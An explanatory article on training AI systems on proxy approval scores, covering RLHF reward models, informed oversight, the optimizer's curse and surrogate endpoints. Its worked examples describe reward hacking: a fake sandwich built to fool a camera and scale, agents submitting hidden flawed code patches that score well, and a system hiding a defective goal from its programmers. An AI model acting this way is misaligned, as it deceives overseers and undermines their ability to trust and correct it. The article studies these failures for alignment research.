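# When training on a proxy approval score matches training on the true objective

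## Training on approval when true value cannot be measured

In reinforcement learning, a computer system tries actions, receives a score for each one, and becomes more likely to take actions like those that scored well. In a board game, the score can be one for a win, zero for a draw, and minus one for a loss. Most of what people want from an AI system has no such scoring rule. No program can compute how good a piece of medical advice or a business plan is, counting all its consequences. So developers ask people, sometimes working with AI assistants, to judge what the system does, and train it on those judgments. The system learns to do what its judges rate highly, which may not be what is actually good. AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as their operators intend, includes the question of when the two coincide and whether anyone can make them do so.

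*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example of a goal that is hard to compute. A team wants an advanced system to produce plans for finding a cure for Parkinson's disease. The team might be happy with a plan to rent computers and search broadly through possible remedies, but very unhappy with a plan to spread robotic laboratories that run experiments quickly and do great harm to the biosphere. A person shown both plans can tell which one is acceptable, but it is hard to write "find a cure without doing anything drastic" as a formula. According to the agenda, naïve attempts usually reward something nobody wanted.

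True value is even harder to measure when outcomes take a long time. Basic science done today may improve cancer treatment in forty years, which is too long to wait for a training reward. Someone has to estimate now both what will happen and how good that would be. The judge can watch early results before scoring an action, but most of the score will still be a forecast.

### One action, two numbers

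In the simplest version of the problem, an *agent* (the system in training) picks a single action, a. An *overseer*, who may be one person, a team or a process that uses AI assistance, reviews the action and gives it an *approval score*, R(a). The action also has a *true value*, U(a), which is how good it is overall by the standard the overseer cares about. Training uses R(a) because nobody can measure U(a).

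Suppose the action is a computer program that the agent has written. U(a) accounts for a security hole that will surface in two years. R(a) is the score a reviewer gives the program before then. Both are based on the overseer's standard, so the gap between them comes from what the reviewer did not know at the time, not from a difference between what the agent and the overseer want.

Real agents take long sequences of actions, which adds difficulties, but every difficulty that arises with a single choice also arises with a sequence.

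### How judgments become a training signal

The best-known form of approval training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. First, developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. Then they collect human preferences between answers and use them to train a *reward model*, a second model that gives each answer a numerical score. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Because the score applies to a whole answer, people only have to recognise the better answer rather than write the ideal one.

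They usually do this by comparison, since people are poor at giving consistent marks on an absolute scale. In the common arrangement that *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, an annotator sees a query and two answers and picks one, and a Bradley-Terry model (a formula for ranking things from pairwise contests) connects the picks to scores. If the two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the model puts the probability that the annotator prefers the first at

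1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

When two options have equal scores, an annotator is equally likely to pick either. An option that leads by one point has about a 73% chance of being picked, and one that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual picks as likely as possible.

The gap between two answers' scores reflects how reliably people prefer one to the other, which can differ a lot from how much better that answer is. If 95% of annotators prefer an answer because of a trivial improvement in tone, the formula puts the two answers about 2.9 points apart. If one answer contains a serious factual error so well hidden that only 55% of annotators pick the sound answer, the gap is 0.2 points.

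The annotator estimates the true value, and the reward model estimates the annotator's judgment. More comparisons should reduce the reward model's error, although good comparisons are expensive. Some developers use a fixed set of comparisons ("offline" RLHF), while others keep collecting new ones during training ("online"), which lets people judge the kinds of answers the system has recently started giving. Neither practice corrects errors that annotators can't see. R(a) can stand for either the overseer's score or the reward model's, but the argument over approval training is mostly about the overseer's, since that would remain a problem even with unlimited data.

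RLHF is now only one part of this stage of training. Lambert describes it alongside fine-tuning on example answers and a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is used for work such as mathematics where a program can check the result. Such checks replace approval only for the qualities they test. For example, passing tests is only part of what makes code good, so someone still has to judge the rest.

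### What the agent knows

Whether a score is a good stand-in for true value depends on what each party knows. Conditional expectation is the standard way to express this precisely, and a small example shows how it works.

Someone rolls a fair die under a cup. The agent gets a glimpse that tells it whether the number is even, and nothing more. The overseer sees nothing. For the overseer, the expected number is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6)/6 = 3.5. If the agent's glimpse showed an even number, only 2, 4 and 6 remain, and the agent's expected number is 4. If the glimpse showed an odd number, it is 3. The notation for the agent's figure is E[X | I], read "the expectation of X given I": the average of X over all the possibilities that the evidence I leaves open, weighted by their probability. (Average the 4 and the 3 and the overseer's 3.5 comes back. The overseer has made no mistake and simply has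 less to go on.)

The agent now chooses between two actions. The first pays the overseer the number on the die, in dollars. The second pays a flat $3.60. An overseer who scores the actions from what they know gives the first 3.5 and the second 3.6, so an agent that maximises the score always takes the flat payment, even when it has seen that the die is even and the first action would pay $4 on average. The overseer therefore receives an average of 20 cents less per round than they would from an agent that used what it saw.

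If the overseer looks under the cup before scoring, the gamble's score equals the number on the die. The agent doesn't know that score in advance, but if it has glimpsed that the number is even, it expects both the score and the gamble's true value to be 4. The *matching condition* is that, for every action open to the agent, the expected score equals the expected true value given what the agent knows: E[R(a) | I] = E[U(a) | I].

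The agent's evidence, I, includes everything it has observed and everything it has worked out. An agent that has spent an hour factoring a very large number knows something that an overseer who has only seen the number does not. Such results are called *logical facts*, and they matter because giving the overseer all of the agent's data does not give them the results of the agent's reasoning.

### Approval-directed agents

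The question of when such a score is good enough took shape in Paul Christiano's writing in 2015 and 2016. Christiano later ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team (Filan, 2021). His earlier proposal was the *approval-directed agent*, which estimates how its overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Unlike a goal-directed chess program, which plays the moves that win, an approval-directed one plays the moves its overseer thinks are good, so a weak overseer limits how well it can play.

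Training on approval is appealing partly because of how it fails. As Taylor and colleagues point out, a system that pursues a slightly wrong goal, and understands that its programmers would fix the goal if they noticed, has a reason to hide the defect. Christiano expected approval-directed agents to fail more gently, because if the overseer rates actions lazily, the agent behaves lackadaisically and someone notices. The overseer's job is also easier, since judging one proposed action takes less work than specifying what the whole future should look like.

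The overseer's ratings need to reflect how much better one action is than another. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent is deciding whether to drive over a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. The agent also thinks its overseer knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If the overseer gives a 1 to the best action and a 0 to anything else, driving across has an expected score of 0.99 and taking a detour has 0.01, so the agent drives. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the detour loses 1 unit of value, a collapse loses 10,000, and a safe crossing loses nothing. The expected loss from driving is then 100 units, against 1 for the detour. The overseer knows everything relevant and always identifies the best action, but the agent still makes the wrong choice because the score doesn't reflect how much worse a collapse is than a detour. If the score fell in proportion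 to the damage, the agent would take the detour.

Taylor and colleagues mention a precedent for the idea, Knox and Stone's 2009 TAMER framework, in which a learner pursues a human trainer's short-term approval. A recent descendant is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which David Lindner of Google DeepMind discussed in an interview with Filan (2025). MONA optimises actions one at a time against a human's sense of whether they are generally good. It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where a system raises its score through a sequence of actions without doing the job.

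Christiano thought a score that captures human preferences perfectly was out of reach, so he asked for one that captures them as far as the agent can tell. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016), a short encyclopedia entry by Jessica Taylor, the agenda's lead author, formalises this weaker requirement for a strong agent that oversees a weaker one by scoring its actions. If the score is an "efficient" estimate of true value relative to the weaker agent (roughly, one whose errors the weaker agent can't predict), then maximising the score is the same as maximising true value from the weaker agent's point of view. Taylor doubts that this is easy to achieve, even when the overseer is smarter, because the agent may have thoughts on the way to its action that the overseer never has. A week later, on 1 April 2016, Christiano published a post about this difficulty, "The Informed Oversight Problem".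 Its title is now the name for the problem of giving the overseer everything the agent knows about the value of its action.

### A right score, and a system that pursues it

Training can also go wrong even when the score is correct. Taylor and colleagues retell an old parable in which the US army builds a neural network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. It does so suspiciously well that the researchers investigate. They find that all the Soviet tanks were photographed on a sunny day and all the American tanks on a cloudy one, and that the network has learned to detect brightness. Every photograph was labelled correctly, but the network learned a rule that would fail on Soviet tanks photographed under cloud. Taylor and colleagues add a similar story that Tom Dietterich told about his own laboratory, where a classifier learned to identify bugs on microscope slides by the size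 of the bubbles.

In the same agenda's lunch example, the fault is instead in the reward signal itself. A system has to put food in a room, and its reward depends on a camera, a scale and a human observer. It produces an object that has the right weight and looks like a sandwich from where the camera and the human are. If it does this during training, it gets full reward, so R(a) is high even though U(a) is low. A system that had learned to pursue R(a) flawlessly would keep producing fake sandwiches.

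Whether the score rewards the right actions is a separate question from whether the trained system will keep choosing by that score in situations that training never covered. Alignment researchers often use the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" for roughly these two questions. Success at one does not help with the other. The matching condition concerns only the score. It assumes an agent that chooses the action with the highest expected score, and the dispute is over whether such an agent would act well.

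Researchers hold four broad views on whether approval scores can match true value. Some think that an overseer who knows everything the agent knows, and more, can give scores that match true value as far as the agent can tell. Others think that agents will keep finding considerations that no overseer sees, because the thinking behind an action happens in the agent. A third group shares this worry but is more hopeful and proposes training the agent to disclose what it knows, for instance by submitting a report with each action. A fourth group expects that the scores will never match true value exactly (Lambert calls the reward signal in RLHF "at best a proxy objective") and concludes that developers have to limit how hard the agent optimises them.

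## The condition under which the score and the true value pick the same actions

Under the matching condition, E[R(a) | I] = E[U(a) | I] for every action a open to the agent, an agent that pursues the score does as well as one that pursues the true value. An example shows what can go wrong without this condition. An agent writes a software patch, and a reviewer scores it. With probability 0.9 the patch is sound and has a true value of 1. With probability 0.1 it contains a flaw that will do damage later, and its true value is −5. The reviewer can't tell a sound patch from a flawed one, so every patch gets the average score, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4. The agent can instead use a plain workaround, whose true value and score are both 0.3.

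These scores are right given what the reviewer knows. But suppose the agent knows whether its patch is sound. To maximise true value, it would submit sound patches and replace flawed ones with the workaround, for an average value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93. But it gets a higher score by submitting every patch, since a patch scores 0.4 and the workaround scores 0.3, even though the average true value is then only 0.4. The first policy would score 0.39 on average, so training pushes the agent slightly away from it.

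The outcome is much worse if the agent can choose which kind of patch to write and flawed ones take slightly less effort, perhaps because they skip a tedious check. Both kinds score 0.4, so the agent writes only flawed patches, each worth −5. Eventually the reviewer notices the damage and marks all patches down to −5. The agent then switches to the workaround, worth 0.3, and still writes no sound patches.

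| Agent and reviewer | What the agent does | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent maximises true value | Submits sound patches, otherwise uses the workaround | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| Agent maximises the score | Submits every patch | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Agent maximises the score, flawed patches slightly cheaper | Writes only flawed patches | 0.40 | −5 |
| The same, once the reviewer distrusts all patches | Uses the workaround | 0.30 | 0.30 |

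The condition has to hold for every action open to the agent, including those it never takes. In the last row, the score equals the true value for every action the agent takes, so an audit of the record would find no problem. But a sound patch, which the agent never produces, would score −5 and be worth 1, and the record contains no data on it.

### What the condition guarantees

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each possible state of the agent's evidence. Write π for the rule and π(I) for the action it picks when the evidence is I. If the matching condition holds, every such policy earns the same expected score as expected true value:

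E[R(π(I))] = E[ E[R(π(I)) | I] ] = E[ E[U(π(I)) | I] ] = E[U(π(I))].

The first and last steps use the law of iterated expectations. As with the die under the cup, averaging within each state of the evidence and then across the states gives the overall average. The middle step uses the matching condition. Once the evidence is known, π(I) is a single action, and the condition makes that action's expected score equal to its expected value. If a policy picks actions partly by flipping a coin, the result can count as part of I.

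Since the two totals agree for every policy, the policy with the highest expected score also has the highest expected value. Training on the score also works for agents that never find the best policy, because any change that raises the expected score by 0.1 raises the expected value by 0.1. The reviewer doesn't have to be right about any single action, as long as the errors average out to zero given what the agent knows.

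The same scores can therefore be good enough for one agent but not for another, depending on what each knows about its patches. If the agent knew no more than the reviewer does, each patch's expected value would be 0.4, the same as its expected score, and submitting every patch would be the right policy. When the agent learns that a patch is flawed, the patch's expected value drops to −5, but its expected score stays at 0.4.

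Equality is also close to necessary. Suppose the expected score equals the expected value for every policy that uses I. If two such policies differ only in one situation, where one picks action a and the other picks a′, then switching between them must change the expected score and the expected value by the same amount. So within each situation the gap between expected score and expected value is the same for all actions, and across situations the gaps average to zero.

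Christiano's informal version is a reward that captures preferences "for all that the agent can tell". He explained this to mean that if two outcomes have the same expected reward, the agent can't predict which one the overseer would prefer. The patch reviewer fails this test because sound and flawed patches both score 0.4 even though the agent knows which is better. Taken literally, the test would also pass a score that ranked actions from worst to best, because such a score has no misleading ties. Christiano clearly wanted a score that rises with value, and the equation includes that requirement.

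Jessica Taylor's "efficient estimate", in the entry signed jessicat, is closer to the matching condition, E[R(a) | I] = E[U(a) | I]. If the agent can't predict the estimate's error, the expected error E[R(a) − U(a) | I] is zero for every action, which is equivalent to that condition.

### How much weaker the condition can be

An agent can pick the right action without the score and the value being equal. Decision theorists usually treat the zero point and the unit of a utility function as arbitrary, much like those of a temperature scale. As the philosopher Sven Neth notes in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a utility function is normally unique only up to a positive affine transformation, meaning that one can multiply it by a positive number and add a constant. The matching condition can be relaxed in the same way, with a multiplier and a constant that depend on the agent's evidence:

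E[R(a) | I] = c(I) · E[U(a) | I] + b(I), where c(I) > 0.

When the agent compares two actions in the same situation, b(I) cancels, and the difference in expected score is c(I) times the difference in expected value. Because c(I) is positive, the action with the higher expected value also has the higher expected score. A reviewer who adds two points to every score on Fridays, or who doubles every score, therefore doesn't change how the actions rank. Reward models trained on comparisons rely on b not affecting this ranking, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. If annotators only compare answers to the same query, their choices don't determine b for any query.

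The multiplier c(I) can vary freely only if the agent can do its best in each situation separately. Often it can't, because it may have limited time to divide between jobs, or training may improve one kind of answer while making another worse. In those cases c(I) acts as a weight on each situation. Suppose the reviewer can now recognise flaws, and the agent writes one patch for a payment system and one for an internal dashboard. It doesn't know whether either patch is sound, and it has time to check only one. Checking lets it replace a flawed patch with the workaround, which on the dashboard raises the average value from 0.4 to 0.93, a gain of 0.53. On the payment system everything matters ten times as much, so the gain is 5.3. If the reviewer marks both programs on the same scale, the agent expects 0.53 more points whichever patch it checks. It may then check the dashboard patch just because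 that takes slightly less effort, and so gain 4.77 less in true value. To prevent this, c has to be the same in both situations.

The added term b(I) is harmless only if the agent cannot influence which situations come up. An agent that takes a long sequence of actions may be able to steer towards situations where reviewers are generous, and so receive a high b(I) without doing anything useful.

If an agent always knew the outcome, the condition could be relaxed further, and the score would only have to put outcomes in the right order. Neth's main result about when pursuing a proxy backfires holds under any rescaling that keeps the order, but his model mostly leaves out uncertainty. For an uncertain agent, the score must also get the distances between outcomes right, as the bridge example showed. Suppose a reviewer who can see flaws gives 1 to a sound patch, 0.5 to the workaround and 0 to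 a flawed patch. The order is correct, but an agent that is 80% sure its patch is sound expects a score of 0.8 and submits it. The patch's expected true value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2, which is worse than the workaround's. The true values favor submitting the patch only if the agent is more than 88% sure it is sound.

Small errors in the score do limited harm if they are small for every action. If the expected score and the expected value never differ by more than ε, an agent that maximises the score loses at most 2ε of expected value. In the worst case, the score is ε too high for the action the agent picks and ε too low for the best one. For the patch reviewer, the largest error over all the actions the agent could take is 5.4, on flawed patches. The bound is therefore 10.8, which is too large to give much assurance.

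### Four properties that fall short

People often judge a scoring system by properties that are easier to check than the matching condition, such as whether the score has the right average or correlates strongly with later outcomes. Four such properties sound sufficient.

The patch reviewer's scores equal the true values on average from the start. Patches average 0.4 in both score and value, and the workaround has 0.3 for both. The agent still gets 0.53 less per job than it could, because the average combines patches that the agent can tell apart.

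A score that is right on average at each level of true value, E[R | U] = U, is called *unbiased*, but it can still favour different actions from the true value. Suppose a reviewer can recognise flaws but adds 6 to every patch's score on good days and subtracts 6 on bad days, and the two kinds of day are equally common. The workaround always scores 0.3. Over many days, sound patches average 1 and flawed ones average −5, which are their true values. But an agent that can tell the reviewer's mood submits every patch on good days, when even a flawed one scores 1, and uses the workaround on bad days, when a sound patch would score −5. Its average score is 3.35, while its average value is 0.35. Unbiasedness would be sufficient if it held given everything the agent observes, but here the agent observes the mood, and the score is biased once the mood is known.

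A score R is calibrated if items with a given score have that true value U on average, or E[U | R] = R. The original patch reviewer is perfectly calibrated on the mix of patches the agent used to submit, where patches that scored 0.4 were worth 0.4 on average. Training changes that mix. Once the agent has moved to flawed patches that take little effort, a score of 0.4 corresponds to a value of −5.

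A high correlation between the score and the true value protects the overseer only while the agent stays close to the mix of patches on which the correlation was measured. Suppose that of every 1,000 patches, 900 are sound, 99 have a flaw the reviewer can see, and one has a flaw the reviewer can't see. The reviewer gives −5 for a visible flaw and 1 for everything else, so the correlation is above 0.99. If the agent learns to make the hidden flaw and saves effort by doing so, every patch scores 1 but is worth −5.

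The agent moves towards the hidden flaw because making the patch sound uses resources and doesn't raise the score. Neth discusses a general version of this, a theorem that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. In their model, the state of the world has several features, each with a lowest possible level, and having more of any feature uses up limited resources. The proxy includes only some of the features. As the proxy approaches its maximum, every feature it leaves out falls to its lowest level, because any resources still used on that feature could instead increase one the proxy includes. In the patch example, soundness is a feature the proxy leaves out, and −5 is the patch's value when soundness is at its lowest level.

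Whether people end up worse off depends on where they started. In Neth's illustration, true value is happiness plus beauty, x + y, and resources limit the two to combinations where 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. The best combination has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Maximising happiness alone leads to about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. That is a loss for a world that began with 3 of each and a small gain for one that began with 2 of each. Neth's condition for a certain loss is that the proxy omits a feature so important that losing it would make the world worse than it is now, whatever happened to everything else. He finds this plausible for most proxies. The theorem covers only where optimisation ends up, not how soon the harm would begin.

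### The same condition in medical statistics

Medical statisticians worked on a version of this problem decades ago. A trial that waits for patients to die is slow and expensive, so researchers would like to judge a treatment by something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, counted such a measure as a valid "surrogate" only if, among patients with the same surrogate history, the rate of the true endpoint (death, say) does not depend on which treatment they received. Tumour size fails this test for a cancer drug that shrinks tumours but is dangerously toxic, because the drug also affects survival by a route that bypasses the tumour. A surrogate is therefore valid only for particular treatments. Prentice thought blood pressure might serve to compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not drugs that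 lower cholesterol. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed that a drug can improve a surrogate and still increase deaths. Doctors treated heart attack survivors who had frequent extra heartbeats, hoping that suppressing the beats would prevent deaths. They assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only after checking that a drug suppressed the beats. After an average of ten months, according to Journal Watch, 63 of the 755 patients on flecainide or encainide (8.3%) had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

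Economists and technology companies now use a descendant of Prentice's idea called the *surrogate index*. Developed by Athey and co-authors, it predicts a long-run outcome Y from early measurements S and background characteristics X. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists its assumptions, including Prentice's criterion and a stable relation between early and late outcomes across datasets. In terms of averages, the criterion is E[Y | T, S, X] = E[Y | S, X], where T is the treatment. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) warns that treatments commonly violate it by affecting the outcome through channels that bypass the surrogate, and that researchers can't check it directly unless they observe treatment and long-run outcome together. More early measurements can capture some of these channels, but a hidden common cause of early and late outcomes can still make the index misleading. *Nonparametric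 Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how a change could then raise short-term engagement while lowering long-term retention. The criterion carries over to approval training almost unchanged. Let S be everything the overseer sees, and let the score be the overseer's best estimate of the true value U, R = E[U | S]. If the agent's evidence I adds nothing to S for predicting U, so that E[U | I, S] = E[U | S], then averaging both sides given I yields the matching condition, E[U | I] = E[R | I]. The criterion fails in the patch example because the agent knows about the flaw and nothing the reviewer sees reveals it.

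### Errors the agent can and cannot predict

The reviewer's moods do no harm if the agent can't tell a good day from a bad one. A sound patch then has an expected score of (7 − 5)/2 = 1 and a flawed one (1 − 11)/2 = −5, so the agent submits the right patches and averages 0.93, even though the reviewer's errors are as large and as frequent as before. The agent is also safe to use if the mood shifts the workaround's score by the same amount as every other score, even when the agent knows the mood, because the error is then part of b(I) and cancels.

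Unpredictable errors average out with enough data, but they slow learning. Suppose a sound patch beats the workaround by 0.7, and the reviewer's mood moves the patch's score by 6 in either direction. The agent then needs about 300 scored patches before their average is two standard errors above the workaround's score.

Some errors start as noise but become predictable during training. If a reviewer misjudges the same patch differently each time, the errors average out. But a reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so an agent that tries many answers will learn to give the ones the model overrates. The agent's evidence includes what it has learned in training, so it can now predict these errors. More training on the same reward model makes this worse because the agent has more chances to find overrated answers.

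### The optimizer's curse

The highest of several estimates tends to be too high, even when the person choosing knows nothing beyond the estimates. Suppose three patches are all worth exactly zero, and a reviewer estimates each one's value with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that patch and trusts its estimate will overestimate its value by 0.85 on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect, which grows with the number of options. Luke Muehlhauser's post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook figure of about two standard deviations for thirty options.

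The curse is weaker when the options' true values are further apart, since the highest-scoring option is then more likely to be the best one. But it weakens more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, their paper gave an expected disappointment of 0.22. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced this figure to an error in their simulation and raised it to 0.54. At two standard deviations apart, the chooser picks the best option 92% of the time but is still disappointed by 0.21 on average.

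These estimates satisfy E[R | U] = U, as the moody reviewer's scores did. Someone choosing between options needs the reverse, the average true value given the estimates, because they know the estimates but not the true values. Smith and Winkler call this issue "proper conditioning" in a passage quoted by a commenter on Muehlhauser's post. To calculate that average with Bayes' rule, the chooser starts with a *prior*, a distribution of how much such options tend to be worth, and combines it with the estimates to get a *posterior mean* for each option. The chooser then picks the option with the highest posterior mean.

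Suppose the true values of patches vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the reviewer's errors have the same spread. Half the variance of the estimates is then error, so the posterior mean is half the estimate. The highest of three estimates averages 1.20, but the patch chosen for it is worth 0.60 on average, which matches its average posterior mean.

The reason is the same as in the proof of the matching condition. The choice depends only on the full set of estimates, V, and given V, the expected value of the chosen option is its posterior mean. The chosen option's true value and its posterior mean are therefore equal on average over all possible V, so the expected disappointment is zero.

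If all the estimates are equally reliable and share the same prior, this correction lowers the chooser's expectations without changing the choice. If their reliability differs, it can change the choice too. Another commenter on Muehlhauser's post imagines ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One label reads 50 and has essentially no error. The other nine can be wrong by almost 20 coins either way, and the highest of them reads 60. That label is probably too high, because it is the highest of nine unreliable ones. In the example, each of those nine boxes holds 45 coins, so the box labelled 50 is the better choice.

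All this depends on the prior. If all three patches are actually worth zero and the chooser only halves the estimates, an average disappointment of 0.42 remains. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) makes the general point that posterior means remove the curse only if the prior matches the actual distribution of true values. One reader of Muehlhauser's post complained that it isn't obvious which prior to use. Hierarchical Bayesian analysis partly addresses this by estimating the prior from the options themselves. If the estimates vary more than the reviewer's known error rate would explain, it treats the excess as real variation. Andrew Gelman's post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler's paper took this approach, as did a similar article of his own a year later.

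Smith and Winkler's chooser sees only the estimates, whereas an agent in training also has its own evidence. The patch reviewer's 0.4 is already the correct posterior mean under a correct prior, yet an agent that maximises it earns 0.4 when it could have earned 0.93. Shrinking the 0.4 further doesn't help, because a single score for all patches can't distinguish sound patches from flawed ones. The proof holds for a chooser who knows no more than the evidence behind the posterior means, so it applies to approval training if the overseer's evidence includes everything the agent knows about the value of its actions.

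## The view that a better-informed overseer is enough

In February 2016, Christiano published "Adequate oversight", a post about an overseer who knows everything the agent knows and more. He argued that this overseer can simply score each action at the value they expect it to have. An agent that maximises those scores then does what is best by the overseer's standard, as far as the agent can tell.

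Training an agent can be useful even when the overseer knows more, because the overseer can be slow and expensive. A team of experts with AI assistants might need a day for a decision that the agent makes in a second. The team can score a sample of decisions during training, and the agent can then make the rest alone.

### A finer partition

Christiano's model has two perfect Bayesians, who start with a probability for every possible world, update by Bayes' rule, and can do unlimited computation. Each one's evidence is a *partition* of the possible worlds into groups. A reasoner knows which group contains the actual world but can't distinguish the worlds within that group. In the example of the die under the cup, the agent's glimpse sorts six worlds into two groups, odd and even. Someone who lifts the cup has six groups of one world each. That partition is *finer*, because each of its groups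 lies within one of the agent's groups, so whoever has it knows everything the agent knows.

Suppose an agent decides whether to buy used cars for an overseer. The agent sees only a car's mileage, while the overseer also sees a mechanic's report. Neither knows whether the gearbox will last. A purchase is worth $3,000 if the gearbox lasts and −$7,000 if it fails, and declining is worth $0.

| Mileage | Report | Chance of this report at this mileage | Chance the gearbox lasts | Overseer's score for buying |
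|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Good | 75% | 90% | 2 |
| Low | Bad | 25% | 50% | −2 |
| High | Good | 25% | 90% | 2 |
| High | Bad | 75% | 50% | −2 |

For a low-mileage car, the agent expects a score of 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−2) = 1. It can also calculate the expected true value directly. The gearbox lasts in 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80% of such cars, so buying one is worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−7) = 1 on average. For a high-mileage car, both figures are −1. The agent buys low-mileage cars and declines the others, which is the best anyone could do knowing only the mileage.

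The two figures agree for any numbers in the table. Write J for the overseer's evidence and I for the agent's. The overseer's score is R(a) = E[U(a) | J], and because J includes everything in I, the law of iterated expectations gives

E[R(a) | I] = E[ E[U(a) | J] | I ] = E[U(a) | I],

which is the matching condition. The agent still doesn't become as good a buyer as the overseer. A quarter of the low-mileage cars it buys have bad reports, and the overseer would have refused them.

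The proof fails if the agent knows even one thing about the car's value that the overseer doesn't. Suppose the agent test-drives each car and hears whether it rattles. An overseer who has read a hundred service histories may know far more about cars overall, but neither partition is finer than the other, and the agent can profit by buying rattling cars that look good on paper. "Better informed" therefore has to mean that the overseer knows everything relevant that the agent knows, which is a much stronger condition than knowing more overall.

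### When the agent's observations add nothing

As with Prentice's surrogates, the overseer can miss some of what the agent observes, as long as the missing observations add nothing about value to what the overseer already knows. Suppose the agent has a smudged copy of a contract and the overseer has a clean one. Only the agent knows where the smudges are, but the overseer knows everything the agent knows about the contract itself.

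Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, prove a related result about when an AI should defer. In their game, an AI and a human want the same outcome, and each observes part of the situation. The AI can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. Its observations are "redundant" if they reveal nothing further about the situation once the human's observations are known. In that case, the AI always waits in some optimal pair of strategies. If the human's observations are redundant instead, the AI never waits in some optimal pair. The AI in this game pursues the true value without any approval score, so the result is analogous to Christiano's but doesn't test it. The result also assumes that the human is perfectly rational and that asking for their attention has no downside.

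When each side knows something the other doesn't, it can be a mistake for the AI to wait for the human's approval. In one of their examples, a human wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI has written code that works on only one version, and knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running code made for 1.0 is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. Running code made for 2.0 is worth −5 on version 1.0, because it crashes the computer, and 5 on version 2.0. If the AI always waits, the human does best by approving the code only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI instead runs code made for 1.0 without asking and waits only with code made for 2.0, the average rises to 1.75.

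Garber and colleagues show that an overseer who gradually learns more can't count on the AI deferring more often along the way. More information for the human never lowers the pair's best achievable payoff, but it can make the AI defer less often in optimal play. An optimal policy in which the AI always defers is guaranteed only when the AI's observations are fully redundant.

### When the overseer and the agent have different priors

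The agent and the overseer in the car example agree on every percentage in the table. In technical terms they have a *common prior*, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same evidence. Without one, the agent's expected score is

E_agent[ E_overseer[U(a) | J] | I ].

Christiano described this as a hybrid in which the agent's prior determines how likely each thing the overseer might know is, and the overseer's prior determines how good the action is in each case.

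The hybrid isn't necessarily a compromise between the agent's beliefs and the overseer's, because it can lead the agent to decline a purchase that both favor. Suppose the agent thinks that only 40% of low-mileage cars get good reports, and that the reports are uninformative because 90% of the gearboxes last whatever the report says. Buying a low-mileage car is then worth 2 by the agent's beliefs and, given only the mileage, 1 by the overseer's. But the agent's expected score is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × (−2) = −0.4, so it doesn't buy the car.

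Christiano accepts the hybrid anyway, and there is a good case for doing so. Training tests the agent's opinion about how often reports are good, because every score reflects a report. If the overseer's 75% estimate is right, the agent will learn it after enough cars, and its expected score will rise to 1, matching the overseer's expectation. Training can't settle their disagreement about gearboxes, because nobody measures true value. Since the agent exists to serve the overseer, it makes sense to judge the car by the overseer's beliefs. But if the overseer is wrong about gearboxes, the agent will act on the same mistake.

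### Whose beliefs should count

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, has given a more general defense of using human beliefs. Many alignment proposals would have an AI learn what a person values and then pursue those values using the AI's own, presumably better, beliefs. Demski argues that the AI should instead take the action with the highest expected utility according to the person's beliefs. He first called this "policy approval" and later "policy alignment".

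One of his reasons is that you can't separate a person's beliefs from their values by looking only at their choices. Suppose someone ignores all evidence that love isn't real. They may be almost certain that love is real, or they may not care what happens in a world without it. Both explanations predict the same behaviour. An AI has to separate the person's beliefs from their values if it is to replace only the beliefs, but not if it uses both together.

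Demski also gives an example with Omega, the reliable predictor of many decision-theory puzzles. Omega puts money in a box, and an AI can take either all of it or half. Omega puts in $1,000 if it predicts that the AI will take half, and $10 otherwise. The AI starts with a large database of theorems that happens to include a proof of what Omega does. The AI therefore already knows how much money is in the box, so it takes everything and gets $10. A person without the proof would reason that an AI which takes half gets $500 and an AI which takes everything gets $10. An AI that chose by the person's beliefs could therefore take half and get $500.

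A critic replied that the AI in this story is bad at maximising utility. With a sound decision theory, and without the proof among its starting assumptions, it could get the $500 using its own beliefs. Demski answered that it is hard to remove the right amount of knowledge, since an AI that starts out knowing too little can't understand the situation at all. He thinks the person's own beliefs are the natural point at which to stop removing knowledge.

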